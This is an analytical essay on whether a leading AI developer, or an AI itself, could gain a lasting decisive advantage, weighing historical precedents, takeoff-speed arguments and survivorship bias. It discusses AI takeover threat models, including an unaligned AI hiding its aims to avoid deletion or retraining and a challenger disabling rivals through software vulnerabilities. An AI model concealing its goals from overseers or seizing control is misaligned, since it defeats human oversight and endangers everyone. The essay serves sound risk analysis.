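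Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress is that a slightly worse version of any impressive machine could usually be built a little earlier and was usually worth having. Chess programs improved gradually, and British output rose along a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the step from chimpanzees to humans, which was sudden by the standards of evolution. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains could go unused for a long time. The essay compares this to a company with excellent products but no sales department, whose sales jump when it sets one up. AI companies, however, are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the easy gains early. Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

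Smooth progress alone doesn't keep the runners-up close, because one laboratory could improve smoothly while the others stood still. Christiano also has to claim that the early versions are profitable enough to attract many competitors, who then learn from the leader and from each other.

Even if rivals keep following the leader, how close they stay depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that capability grows at the same rate as output and that the runner-up is a year behind. If output doubles every four years, the leader is only about 1.19 times as capable (2^(1/4)). If output doubles every year, the leader is twice as capable. To keep the ratio at 1.19, the runner-up would have to cut its delay from twelve months to three. So a gradual takeoff keeps rivals nearly equal only if their delay shrinks as growth speeds up.

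Christiano concedes that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. This matters a lot for the aligned incumbent, because a group with an aligned AI and most of the world's compute seems more like a state than a firm. It could therefore keep its discoveries to itself for longer than any start-up could.

### AI as a normal technology

More recent versions of this view rely less on growth curves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while remaining under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and say that adoption is limited by how quickly people and organisations can change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors at first because they put them where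 the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged whole factories around electric power.

If this is right, a lead in the laboratory isn't worth much until other people put the technology to use, and by then rivals may have it too. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because they think the knowledge needed to build it is already too widespread for restrictions to work and that relying on a few developers would make society more fragile.

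The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are adopting AI much faster than the comparison suggests. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but its doctors can ask a chatbot for advice today. The group's scenario *AI 2027* suggests a more serious problem. In it, the company that builds the most capable AI is its first heavy user and uses it for AI research, which slow adoption by hospitals and factories would hardly delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives good reason to expect gradual economic effects, but it doesn't show that a leader must wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI before extending its lead.

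### The assumption that a lead will last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues against the idea of a lasting lead because governments are using it to justify dropping safety rules. Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow developers down enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than rushing takes away.

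Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread despite the cost of data centres, American controls on chip exports and the difficulty of switching suppliers, which others expect to preserve a lead. Training a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost about $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and other developers soon built on them. Researchers change jobs often, and confidentiality agreements can't stop them from taking their general know-how with them. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year, although the United States had roughly ten times as much computing infrastructure as China.

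The evidence on cost shows that a follower can soon afford to reach the leader's old level of capability. It is weaker evidence that the gap in capability will shrink, since the leader can use the same cheaper methods to train a better model. Still, the American advantage in hardware had not produced a proportionate advantage in capability, which counts against the view that a large share of compute guarantees a large lead.

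Abiri warns, however, that whoever deploys AGI weapons first might gain a "potentially irreversible advantage". If so, a lead of a few months could be enough to secure it, even if the lead would otherwise have faded quickly. He acknowledges that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive. His case against racing then has to rest on the danger of deploying systems that nobody can control, which is a good argument but separate from the claim that leads fade.

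### What has to be true of AI

Leads in AI will leak away like earlier ones only if rivals can learn from the leader. Rivals needn't learn everything, but the size of the remaining lead depends on how fast they learn. Suppose a leader is 30 ideas ahead, loses half of its secrets every year and makes 10 new discoveries a year that it keeps private. It is 25 ideas ahead after one year and 22.5 after two, and its lead eventually settles at 20. In general, if it makes *p* private discoveries a year and a fraction *f* of its secrets leaks each year, its lead settles at *p*/*f*.

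Leaks therefore limit a lead without ending it. To keep the 300 private ideas it needed to dominate the world, as in Kokotajlo's table, a leader would have to make 150 private discoveries a year if half of its secrets leaked each year, but only 30 if a tenth did. If it stopped making discoveries, its lead would shrink towards zero.

No single step can be very large, either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Computer chess made a jump of just over five years in 2007. AI Impacts says a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large jump of this kind. Five years is well short of the 30 that Kokotajlo thought decisive, though his figure was for a country's whole military power and can't be compared directly with a chess rating.

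The last requirement is that rivals have time to copy the leader. Navies could copy a new kind of warship because its first owner rarely used it to destroy their shipyards at once. If an AI can disable its rivals in a week, they won't benefit from methods that would have leaked in six months. Hanson and Christiano can reply that a leader who is only slightly ahead couldn't do this. That is true if attack and defence are evenly matched, but a small lead in finding software vulnerabilities might be enough to break into many systems before anyone fixes them.

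### The aligned incumbent's lead fades too

If diffusion would erode an unaligned AI's lead, it would also erode the lead of a group with an aligned AI, perhaps faster if the group slows its research to make it safer. Hanson concluded that if there were one dominant AI, keeping its values from drifting might be enough to protect the world. With many AIs of similar ability, it would also take strong global governance, which he thought would be hard to achieve.

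The incumbent might keep most of its resources even if it loses its technological advantage. Hanson's argument relies on the challenger being able to copy the incumbent, and the strategy-stealing argument relies on the reverse. If both can copy, both should grow at about the same rate, so an incumbent that starts with 99% of the compute should still have about 99% later.

That share would still protect the incumbent in open economic competition, but not necessarily against an attack such as an engineered disease. It would therefore have to use its early lead to prepare defences against weapons its rivals don't have yet, and finish before the lead ran out.

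## The view that self-improving AI has no historical precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts most of the facts in Hanson's case that early leads fade, but he doesn't think they limit what AI can do. Farmers, factory owners and engineers all thought with the same kind of brain, so past growth rates measure what that brain could achieve with more people and better tools. Improving the mind that does the inventing would be a different process, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect growth at the old rates.

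In his 2008 posts, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky traces this pattern back to the start of life. Natural selection produced cats, which did nothing to improve natural selection. On the rare occasions when evolution changed its own workings, as with sexual reproduction, everything afterwards went faster. Similarly, people invented writing and science, which improved how they think a little, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky pictures someone jumping from island to island, where each good island tends to have better ones nearby, so the jumper makes faster and faster progress without getting better legs. An AI that could redesign itself would also improve the abilities that the legs represent.

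Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the argument with a calculation. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the engineers would then think twice as fast and need only 9 months for the second. The third would take 4.5 months, and an infinite series of doublings would take 36 months in total.

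He doesn't believe the figure of 36 months, and real computers would run into physical limits. But he thinks progress would have to speed up unless chips happened to become much harder to design just as AIs took over the work. He also considers minds that run a million times faster than ours. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of the computer pioneer Alan Turing, and it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

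### When a trend stops being a guide

Yudkowsky accepts forecasts from past cases when the new case is much like them. For example, the date you finished your Christmas shopping last year is a better guide to this year's date than a detailed plan, because people who imagine each step tend to be too optimistic. When the causes themselves change, he thinks we have to reason about the new causes and draw only loose conclusions that the evidence strongly favours. He was willing to say that AI should speed up progress, but not by how much.

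Yudkowsky borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but this was while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky thinks growth rates depend on human engineers in the same way, so they are unlikely to stay the same if the engineers are no longer human.

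His best example is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction sustains itself only if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the pile produces by splitting atoms, is at least 1. Neutrons that escape or are absorbed without splitting an atom lower this average. As Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of the pile in stages, the neutron count rose each time and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi predicted that the count would climb without levelling off, because he knew that *k* was about to pass 1. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected another plateau.

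Fermi could make this prediction because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well, so the example supports his method better than his forecast. We may be right to distrust the old trend without knowing what should replace it.

In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson complained that the essay called his use of historical trends arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating rates. The essay argues that we can't tell where a trend applies without first thinking about causes. For example, nobody would work out whether a huge nuclear bomb on New York could wipe out humanity by checking how long past economic transitions took. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Hanson's complaint, because knowing that a trend may not apply doesn't tell us how fast AI will improve.

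In 2008 Hanson saw a 25–50% chance that the historical trend would not continue roughly as before, so he was less committed to it than this dispute suggests. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore about what would follow if the trend broke. Hanson thought that people invent new theories about distant events far too easily, and that we should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar ones.

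### From faster progress to dominance

Self-improvement could make AI progress extremely fast without putting anyone in charge of the world. Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country with the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Our ancestors, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees.

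Rival AIs could resemble either case. At one extreme, a few secretive projects build AIs too different from each other to share improvements, and the largest gains come near the end. A seven-day lead could then grow until the leading AI could shut down its competitors. At the other extreme, many similar AIs trade improvements freely, and none can pull away. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires both that AI will improve itself quickly and that its improvements won't spread to its rivals.

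Nick Bostrom connected the speed of self-improvement to world domination more directly. In his 2014 book, he argued that whether one project comes to dominate depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to vast superiority, compared with the gaps between projects. If the second project is six months behind and the rise takes three months, the leader finishes three months before its rival begins. If the rise takes five years, the two projects overlap for four and a half years, and the follower has time to learn from the leader or interfere with it.

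In the first case, the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton. Amadori and colleagues quote his definition, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The agency could be an AI or a government.

They call the current form of this argument the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the leader to pull away once AI does most of the research. If a shortage of computing power or energy slows progress, AI might ease the shortage, for instance by designing better chips. In their view, the leader's advantage grows until it can build weapons that rivals can't resist, including cyberattacks that disable their ability to retaliate. It can then neutralise them with little damage to itself.

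The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built. People who accept the rest of the argument but doubt this hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine. They expect the AI to win instead of its owners. The assumption holds for the aligned incumbent, so its position should be very secure if the rest of the doctrine is true.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a more cautious claim in 2025. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes him as writing that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He claimed only that this could happen, and a durable advantage need not amount to domination. He was also writing about export controls, which are meant to deny rivals the best chips, so he evidently didn't expect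 self-improvement to protect the lead without help.

Anthropic went further in a pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. The prediction gives dates, so it can be checked against the next few generations of models.

### A break with history can favour the latecomer

Hanson once summarised Yudkowsky's argument as "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins", whatever its initial disadvantage. In that argument, humanity is the incumbent with almost all the resources, and a single computer overtakes it by improving faster. People who use self-improvement to argue that the first AI's lead will be permanent seldom mention that a second AI could overtake the first in the same way.

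The calculation about computer chips can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose each AI project completes each doubling in half the time of the one before, so that its progress becomes infinite after twice the length of its first doubling. The leader starts in month 0. Two others start a year later, one with the leader's design and one with a better design.

| Project | Starts in month | First doubling takes | Runs off the chart in month |
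|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 18 months | 36 |
| Follower with the same design | 12 | 18 months | 48 |
| Latecomer with a better design | 12 | 6 months | 24 |

The follower with the same design never catches up, because it is always a year behind and in that year the leader becomes overwhelmingly more capable. The latecomer runs off the chart in month 24, when the leader has doubled its ability only once. These numbers are invented, but the argument from self-improvement does not rule out the third row.

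Yudkowsky himself expects something like this. He notes that some AI designs might need centuries to become superintelligent, in which case a project that starts later will get there first. He compares civilisation to someone turning over cards in a deck until a faster-developing AI comes up. He thinks the first AI to take off could dominate, but it need not be the first one built or the one with the most computers.

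His account of early life suggests that large resources offer even less protection. The first replicating molecules may have made tons of copies of themselves. Replacing them all with a few dozen modern cells would have cut the total mass of life to almost nothing. But he thinks that mass would have recovered after a handful of doublings, and evolution would have jumped forward by billions of years, because life's progress depended on how well it searched for better designs. A small challenger with a much better way of improving itself might likewise outgrow an incumbent with 99% of the world's compute.

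The incumbent's own AI would also be looking for better designs, and with most of the world's compute it could probably try many more of them than a challenger could. The incumbent might also notice the challenger and stop it before it caught up. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs, so there may be none left for a latecomer to take over.

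These answers are weaker if the incumbent refuses to use the faster design. A group that wants its AI to remain aligned has to check each new version before letting it design the next. An unaligned AI whose makers skip these checks could go through several versions in the same time. The incumbent might then know about the faster method and still be unable to use it safely. If every design soon reaches a similar ceiling, however, the latecomer can catch up but can't get far ahead, and the incumbent's larger share of compute matters again.

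Whether a break with history helps the leader therefore depends on what determines how fast an AI improves. If the rate depends mostly on present ability or compute, the leader improves fastest and its lead grows, but if it depends mostly on the quality of the design, a newcomer with a better design can win. Proponents of the dominance doctrine take the first case for granted.

### What replaces the historical record

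Someone who sets aside the record of past leads has to rely on claims about how self-improvement works. We can check some of these claims, often against other parts of history. Yudkowsky, for example, lists a dozen facts about growth in chess programs, computer chips, science and human evolution, and proposes that a good theory of self-improvement should agree with all of them. So the claim that self-improving AI has no precedent is too strong even for him. He thinks no past case resembles it as a whole, but that we can learn about its parts from many past cases.

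It is mostly true that people have always been the fixed part of the process, but chip designers have long used computers to design faster computers. Yudkowsky notes that by 2013 the largest processors in one Intel range had over two billion transistors, and that engineers needed computers to help design them. Better chips were therefore already helping to produce better chips, and the result was steady improvement. He can reply that people still did the important thinking. Even so, this feedback makes the change to self-improving AI look more gradual than his picture of the jumper suggests.

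A harder question is whether improvements remain easy enough to find. If each one makes the next much harder, self-improvement dies out, as the reaction in Fermi's pile would with *k* below 1. Chess offers some evidence of such diminishing returns, because each equal gain in a program's rating requires multiplying its computing power. Yudkowsky's main evidence on the other side is that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But he concedes that selection pressure almost certainly increased along the way. Each gain may therefore have required more selection, which would make the timing weaker evidence than it looks.

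AI developers' own records offer a more direct test, but the results so far are inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu fitted two plausible models to data from four developers. One implied that more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, and the other that it can't.

We can also test whether improvements stay inside one project by watching how quickly rivals match new methods. The last premise, that a leader could use superior AI to take control of the world before others respond, is the hardest to test safely. Arguments for it also risk being circular. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson objected that people cite the AI's intelligence to explain why nobody stops its early growth, even though it becomes that intelligent only by growing. A commenter replied that developers could miss the early signs even if the AI was not superintelligent, because they had no good way to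 measure dangerous abilities and no automatic cut-off during training. That is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on how carefully developers monitor their systems, and they can improve their monitoring.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

In 2023 a reader reviewed the debate, including its later instalments, to see whose predictions had come true, and judged that Hanson had done slightly better.

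Yudkowsky was clearly right about two of his disagreements with Hanson. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, but modern AI has made no use of it. Hanson also thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely than not to come before other kinds of human-level AI, and they now seem far behind.

But Hanson did better on questions that matter more for leads. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to use such different designs that an improvement to one would do little for another. Most developers have instead settled on the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement for one usually helps the rest. He had also expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Since 2012, AI has advanced largely through enormous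 increases in computing power. If computing power stays this important, a small project is less likely to overtake everyone else, and an incumbent with most of the world's chips is more likely to keep its lead.

The reader also credited Hanson's method. Yudkowsky had based his view of compute partly on a comparison of human and chimpanzee brains, while Hanson had based his view of shared designs on ordinary economics. This supports Hanson's warning about untested theories, though the evidence is only a handful of predictions.

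Some commenters disputed the scoring. They pointed out that developers usually train new models from scratch, and that it is hard to combine what two separately trained models have learned. Yudkowsky may have been right on that narrower question, even though methods spread easily.

The reader wrote that no AIs were yet independent enough to exchange knowledge, but developers now run groups of AI agents that communicate in ordinary language and share instructions, files and code. This supports Hanson's expectation that AIs would share what they know, although sharing within one company doesn't help its rivals.

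The reader thought it unclear whether AI could do without the knowledge people have built up. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games, but chatbots learned from vast amounts of human writing. Since then, developers have built reasoning models, which Amadori and colleagues describe as better than earlier systems at many tasks in coding, mathematics and science. They are trained partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. The models still start from human writing, so they are only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

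Yudkowsky had also predicted that an AI able to replace a human researcher in one field would be able to learn many other jobs. In 2023 there was little evidence either way, because AI systems couldn't carry out long plans. By May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Such models write software and also work on mathematics and science, which fits Yudkowsky's prediction better than the idea that each skill needs its own specially built parts.

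Yudkowsky also did better on a separate forecast. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano at first gave it less than 4%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores. Since both men had thought this unlikely, it is only modest evidence that Yudkowsky's looser expectations were better.

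These results don't settle the main dispute. Yudkowsky's central prediction is about what happens after an AI becomes good enough to drive its own improvement, and he expects the world to look fairly ordinary until then. The record so far counts against his expectation that improvements would stay local and need little hardware. It is much weaker evidence about how fast an AI would improve once it no longer depended on human researchers.

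## How the choice of historical cases distorts the record

People on every side of this debate cite real historical cases, but they remember them because of how they turned out, so the sample is rarely fair. Someone who expects leads to last may be thinking of Rome or Coca-Cola, while someone who expects them to fade may be thinking of Japan, which caught up with the industrial West in about a century.

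Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that lasted. It can make a short-lived advantage look permanent. Suppose 64 firms each lead a market, and each has an even chance of keeping its lead through each generation. On average, 32 of them still lead after one generation, 16 after two, 8 after three and 4 after four. A historian who studies only those 4 will find that every lead lasted.

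To find the true odds, she would have to count every occasion on which a firm could have lost its lead. There were 64 such occasions in the first generation, then 32, 16 and 8, for a total of 120. Firms lost their leads on 60 of them, or half. The 4 survivors account for only 16 of the 120 occasions and none of the losses. A historian who wrote only about the 60 firms that lost their leads would make the opposite mistake and conclude that no lead lasts.

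### Firms that say they came first

Business researchers once had what looked like strong evidence that the first firm in a market keeps a large advantage. Much of it came from a database called PIMS, in which one person at each business reported whether that business had been a pioneer. The pioneers held 29% of their markets on average, and almost half of them were market leaders.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that the database left out firms that had failed. The survivors' answers were doubtful too, since 52% of the businesses called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market. So Golder and Tellis turned to accounts written while each market was forming, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books to find the first seller in each of 50 product categories. They could not identify a pioneer in 14 of these, such as soap and tea, because the products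 were too old, which left 36.

Old documents help correct the record because people mostly remember the winners. In the 1960s, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer in restaurant franchising and the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains". Most people today would guess that this described McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis started with 17 fairly recent consumer products, such as video recorders and light beer. The results surprised them, so they added 12 categories from a magazine's list of brands that had stayed at or near the top for 60 years, and 7 with famous pioneers. These additions gave pioneers a better chance of looking successful. The table also covers early leaders, the firms with the largest share while each market was first growing.

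| How the markets qualified | Markets | Pioneers that failed | Pioneers' average share | Early leaders that failed | Early leaders' average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent consumer products | 17 | 53% | 6% | 6% | 21% |
| Long-dominant brands | 12 | 50% | 10% | 8% | 30% |
| Famous pioneers | 7 | 29% | 21% | 14% | 42% |
| All | 36 | 47% | 10% | 8% | 28% |

Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed and only 4 still led their markets. Their average share was 10%, against about 30% in the earlier research. Leaving out the failures raises the average to 19%, so their absence from the earlier research explains roughly half of the gap. The rest probably comes from successful firms taking credit for being first. One earlier study listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had entered the market 14 years earlier.

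Fame also makes a large difference. The average pioneer's share was more than three times as high in the markets with famous pioneers as in the recent consumer products. Anyone who reasons from the pioneers they have heard of is relying on cases like those in the third row of the table.

Surveys of surviving firms make early leads look more durable than they are, because they leave out the pioneers that failed. Golder and Tellis didn't remove this bias entirely, because they studied only well-established products. Their sample leaves out pioneers whose whole market never took off, and including them would make the pioneers' record worse.

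But Golder and Tellis found that early leaders, which usually entered years after the pioneer and committed far more money, did much better. Only 8% of them failed, and 53% still led their markets at the time of the study. An aligned incumbent with most of the world's compute resembles these firms more than it resembles a pioneer that was merely first. So the study counts against the idea that being first protects a firm, but gives some support to the idea that a dominant share does.

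Pioneers also failed much more often in durable goods, such as dishwashers and video games (67%), than in nondurable goods, such as soft drinks and detergent (28%). Golder and Tellis attributed the difference to faster technological change, which would be a bad sign for the first group to build a powerful AI. Early leaders, however, were more likely to still be leading in durable goods (61%) than in nondurable ones (44%).

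The record of early leaders may overstate how much a lead helps the firm that holds it. A firm that took an early lead probably had good managers or products, which would have helped it later too. *Market Entry*, a textbook treatment of these studies, describes the same problem with pioneers, whose hidden strengths may both lead them to enter early and raise their market share. An AI developer might likewise stay ahead because it has the best researchers, in which case its lead would last only as long as they stayed.

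Another objection concerns the definition of failure. Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as failed once it stopped selling under its original brand in that category. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47% failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. That distinction matters to an investor, but a firm that disappears this way has still lost its lead.

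Who counts as first also depends on how broadly one defines the market. *Pioneer Strategies* (Lieberman, 2026) discusses a dispute over whether Xerox was a pioneer in copiers or, as Golder and Tellis classified it, a follower. A clearer example from Golder and Tellis's own list is Coca-Cola, which was the pioneer in cola but entered soft drinks 20 years after Vernors, a ginger ale. In AI, the pioneer could be Google, whose researchers published the transformer design in 2017, or OpenAI, which created the mass market for chatbots with ChatGPT in 2022. Anyone who wants to show that the pioneer kept or lost its lead can choose a market definition that supports that conclusion.

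### Followers that caught up

Selecting only the followers that succeeded makes leads look too short. In *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, Baumol (1986) analysed figures for 1870 to 1979 compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison. He found that productivity in the industrialised market economies had converged remarkably, which suggests that a nation's technological lead fades as others learn. He also noticed that less developed countries did not seem to share in this convergence.

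De Long (1988), in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?*, objected that the finding of convergence was "guaranteed by construction". Maddison chose to study countries that had developed successfully and were now rich, so any of the 16 that was poor in 1870 must have grown quickly to be on the list.

Choosing countries by how they finished can create the appearance of convergence in the same way. Suppose there are eight countries, four with an income of 100 and four with 400. In each group, two countries grow fourfold and two grow sixteenfold, so growth doesn't depend on starting income. The groups end with average incomes of 1,000 and 4,000, and the richer group is still four times as rich. If we keep only the countries that finished with at least 1,600, two remain from the poorer group, with an average of 1,600, and all four remain from the richer group, with an average of 4,000. The ratio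 appears to have fallen from 4 to 2.5, although starting out poorer did not make any country grow faster.

To correct this, De Long chose countries by how rich they had been in 1870. He dropped Japan, which was too poor then to qualify, and added seven others, including Argentina, Chile, Ireland and Spain. Convergence became much weaker, and he thought errors in the estimates for 1870 might account for much of what remained.

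This doesn't show that followers never catch up. De Long notes a powerful reason to expect them to, because industrial technology is open to everyone and the gains from adopting it are large. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Herrendorf, 2026) re-examines the economist Dani Rodrik's 2013 finding that labour productivity in manufacturing converged across a broad range of countries, including many developing ones. If Rodrik was right, followers may catch up in some activities and not in others. Anyone who expects AI leads to erode would then need evidence that building AI is an activity in which followers catch up.

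Comparisons between AI developers can have the same flaw. Abiri cited the shrinking gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one as evidence that leads fade. But the best Chinese model by definition comes from whichever follower did best, and many other developers fell further behind or gave up. The comparison therefore makes leads over a typical follower look too short. It is still the right comparison for judging whether the leader has any close rival, which is what an incumbent worried about a single dangerous challenger should ask.

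### Failures nobody hears about

Leaving failures out of the record also misleads people about why some actors succeed. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, pointed out that managers learn by watching other organisations, but can only watch the ones that still exist. Books and the business press make this worse by focusing on the most successful firms. As a result, a risky practice can appear to improve performance even if it does nothing for the average firm.

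In an invented case, 100 cautious firms each make a profit of 5. Another 100 firms bet everything on a new product, and half make 15 while half lose 5. Both groups average a profit of 5. If the firms that lost money then close, an observer sees cautious firms earning 5 and bold ones earning 15, and concludes that boldness triples profits.

Even irrelevant characteristics can look important. Suppose the historian with the 4 surviving leaders checks ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a family owned the firm. Half of the original 64 leaders had each characteristic, and none of the characteristics affected which leaders survived. For any one characteristic, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all 4 survivors have it and a 1 in 16 chance that none does. So the survivors will agree on a given characteristic 1 time in 8, and with ten to check, she should expect at least one to look like a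 reason they survived.

In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004), Denrell remarks that, in hindsight, people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. Cortés destroyed his ships after landing in Mexico so that his men could not retreat, and people now admire his resolve. If a commander had done the same and lost his whole force a week later, we would think him a fool, or might never have heard of him.

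This bias can make leads look too strong or too weak, depending on who took the risks. Seeing only the leaders whose gambles paid off makes gambling look like a safe way to stay ahead, while seeing only the challengers whose gambles paid off makes leaders look easier to overtake than they are.

### Contests that never took place

Lists of wars leave out cases where the stronger side won without fighting. Austria yielded to Germany without a battle in 1938, so the annexation usually doesn't appear in such lists, although Germany got everything it wanted. Because hopelessly outmatched states often yield, the recorded wars include too many close contests.

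Suppose there are 100 disputes, and in 80 of them one side is overwhelmingly stronger. The weaker side gives way in 70 and fights in 10, losing 9. In the other 20 disputes the sides are nearly equal, and all of them lead to war, with the slightly stronger side winning 11. Someone who studies the 30 wars finds that the stronger side won 20, or two thirds. But the stronger side got its way in 90 of the 100 disputes. Judging by wars alone makes a lead in military strength look less valuable than it is.

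The correction is harder to apply to AI. An outmatched government can surrender and keep much of what it had, but an unaligned AI may expect its makers to delete or retrain it if they discover its aims, so it has less reason to give in and more reason to hide until its chances improve. Several years without an open challenge might mean that the incumbent is too strong to attack, or that a challenger is waiting.

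In political science, the traditional balance-of-power theory holds that when one state grows too strong, the others arm or unite against it. In 2008 the American scholars Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the United States was so far ahead that opposing it would be too expensive for the other major powers. *World Out of Balance* (2011), a collection of articles about their book of that name, adds that those powers together had the economic strength to balance it. But China and Russia never concluded a formal agreement, and European opposition to the Iraq war in 2003 ended in a small meeting that critics called the "chocolate summit". A historian looking for contests between America and a rival coalition in those years would find almost none.

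Balance-of-power theory may rest on an unrepresentative sample. Many of its examples come from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped the strongest power, from Napoleon's France to Hitler's Germany. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight other cases covering more than 2,000 years and found that balancing often failed to prevent one state from dominating its neighbours, and that there was no general tendency towards balance. The cases in a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), range from the rise of Rome to East Asia between 1300 and 1900.

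A theorist who looks only at Europe will underestimate how often the strongest power wins. Resistance to such a power probably fails partly because each threatened state would prefer to let others do the resisting, and rival AI developers would have the same incentive. The time a coalition takes to form would also matter.

The wider sample may also be biased, because an ancient region that ended up under one empire may have left better records than one that stayed divided. That would make domination look more common than it was. How a case is counted depends on how success is defined. The Chinese state of Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BC, so balancing against it had failed completely, but its dynasty collapsed about 15 years later. Qin counts as a success for the leader if the question is whether rivals can stop a dominant power, but not if it is whether dominance lasts.

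### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a small challenger can defeat a much larger incumbent. He was responding to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital little more than two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

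Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and more cunning can occasionally conquer a large part of the world. If so, an aligned incumbent may not be safe even with 99% of the world's resources.

Daniel Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso. He argued that all three came from one small region within a few decades, which would be a strange coincidence if they had just been lucky or brilliant. When he began his essay he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro. He predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and then found Afonso. This was a real test of whether successes cluster, but because he was looking for another success, it doesn't show how many expeditions failed.

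Kokotajlo wrote in his essay that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts, since the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, when an audience member asked about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The same nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. He also thought it likely that some attempts to conquer India had failed.

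On those guesses, 2 of the 8 to 14 American expeditions succeeded, a rate of 14% to 25%. If we count only the expeditions that reached a great empire, the rate might be 2 out of 2. Choosing between these figures requires deciding what counts as an attempt. An AI that ran out of computing power before anyone noticed it might correspond to an expedition that starved in the wilderness, and should probably count as a failure.

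Survivorship bias weakens Kokotajlo's argument less than this range suggests, because he claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible. One genuine case establishes that, however many expeditions failed. Even a low success rate would endanger an incumbent that has to defeat every challenger. If ten challengers try independently and each has a 1 in 7 chance, the incumbent defeats them all only about 21% of the time.

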